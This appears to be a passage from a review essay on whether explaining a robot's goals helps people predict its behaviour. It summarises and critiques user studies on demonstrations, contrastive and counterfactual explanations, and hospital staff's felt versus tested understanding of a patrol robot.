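A robot can also show people its goals. The owner who moved the ball had to guess which arrangements would be informative, but a robot that has its own reward function can select the most informative examples for her. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) studies how the robot should choose these examples.

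In one of three simulated tasks, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for going through mud. It will take two extra steps to avoid the mud, because that loses 2 points instead of 3. Someone who sees this learns that the robot avoids mud, but not how strongly. She may expect it to take four extra steps as well. When it goes straight through the mud instead, she learns that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for four steps.

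The second demonstration is informative because it contradicts what she expected. An earlier method judged demonstrations by comparing the robot's path with paths that differed from it by a single action, many of which would never occur to a person. Lee and colleagues' method estimates which rewards the learner still considers possible, works out what she would expect under each, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most of them.

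In a test with 212 people, participants knew which features of each task affected the reward but had to infer how much each one mattered. Coloured shapes replaced mud and other objects, so nobody could rely on knowing that robots avoid mud. After five or seven demonstrations, participants had to find the robot's best path in six new layouts.

| Difficulty of the new layout | Earlier method | Method based on the learner's expectations |
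|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

The scores are the percentage of correct paths. The two methods did not differ significantly when averaged over all levels of difficulty, and the advantage on hard layouts only just reached significance. People taught by the new method also reported more mental effort and rewatched the demonstrations more often. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first examples were too surprising to follow easily.

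Only one version of the new method lowered scores on easy layouts. Half the people taught by the method saw demonstrations that introduced the features gradually, and they got 91 per cent of easy layouts right, as many as any other group. The other half got 75 per cent, so the harm may come from surprising people with all the features at once. Both methods in principle conveyed the same information by the end, so what people learned depended on the order and choice of examples as well as their content.

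These demonstrations come closer to explaining a purpose than a sentence about gaze does, because they show what the robot is trading off. But every group saw demonstrations, and none read the reward in words, so we can compare two ways of showing a goal but can't tell whether either is better than stating it.

### When a full explanation did worse than none

Winikoff tested the explanations that his program derives from a goal-plan tree on 104 people, not counting those whose responses he removed as unreliable. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read only what the system did.

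People trusted the system about half a point more on a five-point scale after contrastive explanations than after full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. He also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people were less inclined to follow a system's recommendation after receiving an explanation, possibly because it contained things they already knew.

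A good explanation should make people doubt a robot that has chosen badly. But Winikoff treats both of his systems as trustworthy, so lower confidence in them counts against the explanations. He didn't ask people to predict anything, though, so a full explanation might still have taught them more about the robot while making them less sure of it.

People did not consistently prefer the explanations that led to more trust. They preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. One of the pancake situations suggests why. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which a reader wondering "why now?" would have needed to know.

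Explanations can also help people judge accountability, a task that involves neither trust nor prediction. In a study of driverless cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, contrastive explanations made people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss, though they did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?".

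### Felt and tested understanding

People may feel that an explanation has helped when it hasn't improved their predictions. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones. Some participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judges whether people have drunk too much to drive. A causal explanation said that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and the counterfactual version said that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty one. Other participants saw an app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. All participants then predicted their app's decisions in 16 new cases.

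In this first experiment, the 177 participants found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but didn't predict the app's decisions more accurately after reading them. Gyevnar and colleagues cite the study as evidence that counterfactuals improve prediction, which this result doesn't support. In the second experiment, people made the decisions themselves instead of predicting the app's, and those who had read counterfactuals were more accurate. People may therefore learn something about drinking and driving from an explanation without learning more about the app.

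In later experiments, Celar and Byrne used apps that gave wrong decisions. People predicted these decisions less accurately in the familiar case of alcohol than in the unfamiliar case of chemicals, whereas they had predicted correct decisions more accurately in the familiar case. Their own beliefs about alcohol probably misled them. A robot's owner could make the same mistake by predicting what a sensible robot would do instead of what hers does, and an explanation that names a sensible purpose might encourage this.

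These apps sort cases into two groups and have no goals to explain, so the results apply to robots only by analogy. But developers of explanation methods can't safely rely on their intuitions about what helps. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations of AI, and fewer than a fifth of those papers tested how users understood the explanations.

Over five weeks in a unit for elderly patients, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, tracked how well staff felt they understood a mobile robot and how well they did when tested on it. The robot patrolled day and night, entering rooms 7,656 times, and sent an alert to the nurses' phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. For some alerts, including those sent when the robot got stuck, staff could press a button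 for a further explanation.

Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part, but few answered every questionnaire because of holidays and shifts. They answered questions about how the robot worked by choosing from five options, and rated how sure they were of each answer. Nineteen answered both just before and just after an introductory tutorial. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

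| Topic | Correct answers, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.13, then 0.42 | 0.14, then 0.53 |
| Not covered | 0.24, then 0.30 | 0.16, then 0.41 |

The tutorial made staff much more confident about matters it had not mentioned, but their answers on those matters improved too little to rule out chance. Accuracy and confidence were measured with different kinds of question, so a confidence of 0.41 isn't necessarily too high for an accuracy of 0.30 (guessing would give about 0.20). The difference in how the two changed is more informative than the gap between them.

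Staff were also more confident the longer they had been logged in, even about features they had had no chance to learn about. Their answers about those features became less accurate with use (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues attribute this to mistaken guesses that nothing in the staff's work corrected. The calculation treats 67 questionnaires as independent, although many came from the same people, so the decline is less certain than it appears.

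Misunderstanding how the robot detects closed doors could affect a nurse's work. The robot registers a door as closed when it can't find a way into the room, so a trolley blocking an open doorway can cause a false alarm. A nurse who thinks the robot recognises doors by sight would not expect this. After a month of using the robot, she might be surer of her mistaken view than on the first day.

The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. It does show why asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor substitute for testing them. Explanations of purpose may be especially likely to make people overconfident, because "it is looking after the patients" sounds complete but leaves out details such as doors and trolleys.

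### Has anyone tested a different task?

Arnold and colleagues think explaining a purpose should help people know what a robot would do in other tasks and situations. Three of these experiments asked people to predict decisions they had not seen, but each changed only part of the situation.

| Experiment | What was new in the test | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues | One more person in the scene | The robot's aim of starting a conversation, and its rule for choosing whom to address |
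| Lee and colleagues | The layout | The task and everything the robot valued |
| Celar and Byrne | The details of the person or chemical | The app and the kind of decision it made |

Lee and colleagues' test comes closest to what Arnold and colleagues have in mind, since people had to apply what they had learned about the robot's reward to places they had never seen. None of the experiments tests transfer to a different task. To test this, researchers could explain to people why a robot went to the corner for the ball, then ask them what it would do if its owner wanted the cup. One group would hear only the robot's next steps, a second its true purpose, and a third a plausible but false purpose. If the third group felt as well informed as the second but predicted the robot's behaviour less accurately, the experiment would show that a true explanation does more than make people feel informed.

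Researchers already have some of the tools needed to test whether explanations of purpose help people. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a simulated wheeled robot whose behaviour stays the same while a language model describes the robot in terms of its beliefs and intentions, its goals and functions, or its mechanisms. They have not yet reported how listeners respond.

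The sample descriptions also differ in accuracy. The version that mentions beliefs calls the robot's destination, a bed, "the cozy spot where I can rest and recharge", although the robot is going there because a user told it to. The mechanical version includes speed commands that contain the destination's coordinates, which suggests that the language model made the commands up. If listeners predicted the robot's behaviour better after one kind of description, the reason might be its accuracy rather than its style. The platform records the robot's stored beliefs, goals and actions, so experimenters could check each sentence against that record before anyone hears it.

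None of these studies measured how well people and robots worked together. The nurses worked alongside their robot, but the researchers tested what they knew about it. Gebellí and colleagues expect trust to depend more on how well people feel they understand a robot, and joint performance to depend more on how well they actually understand it. An experiment could test this with a problem Datteri describes, in which a bin blocks a vacuum robot's dock. An owner who knows that the robot is going to recharge can move the bin before the robot arrives. Researchers could give people different explanations, then compare how often they move the bin with how well they say they understand the robot.
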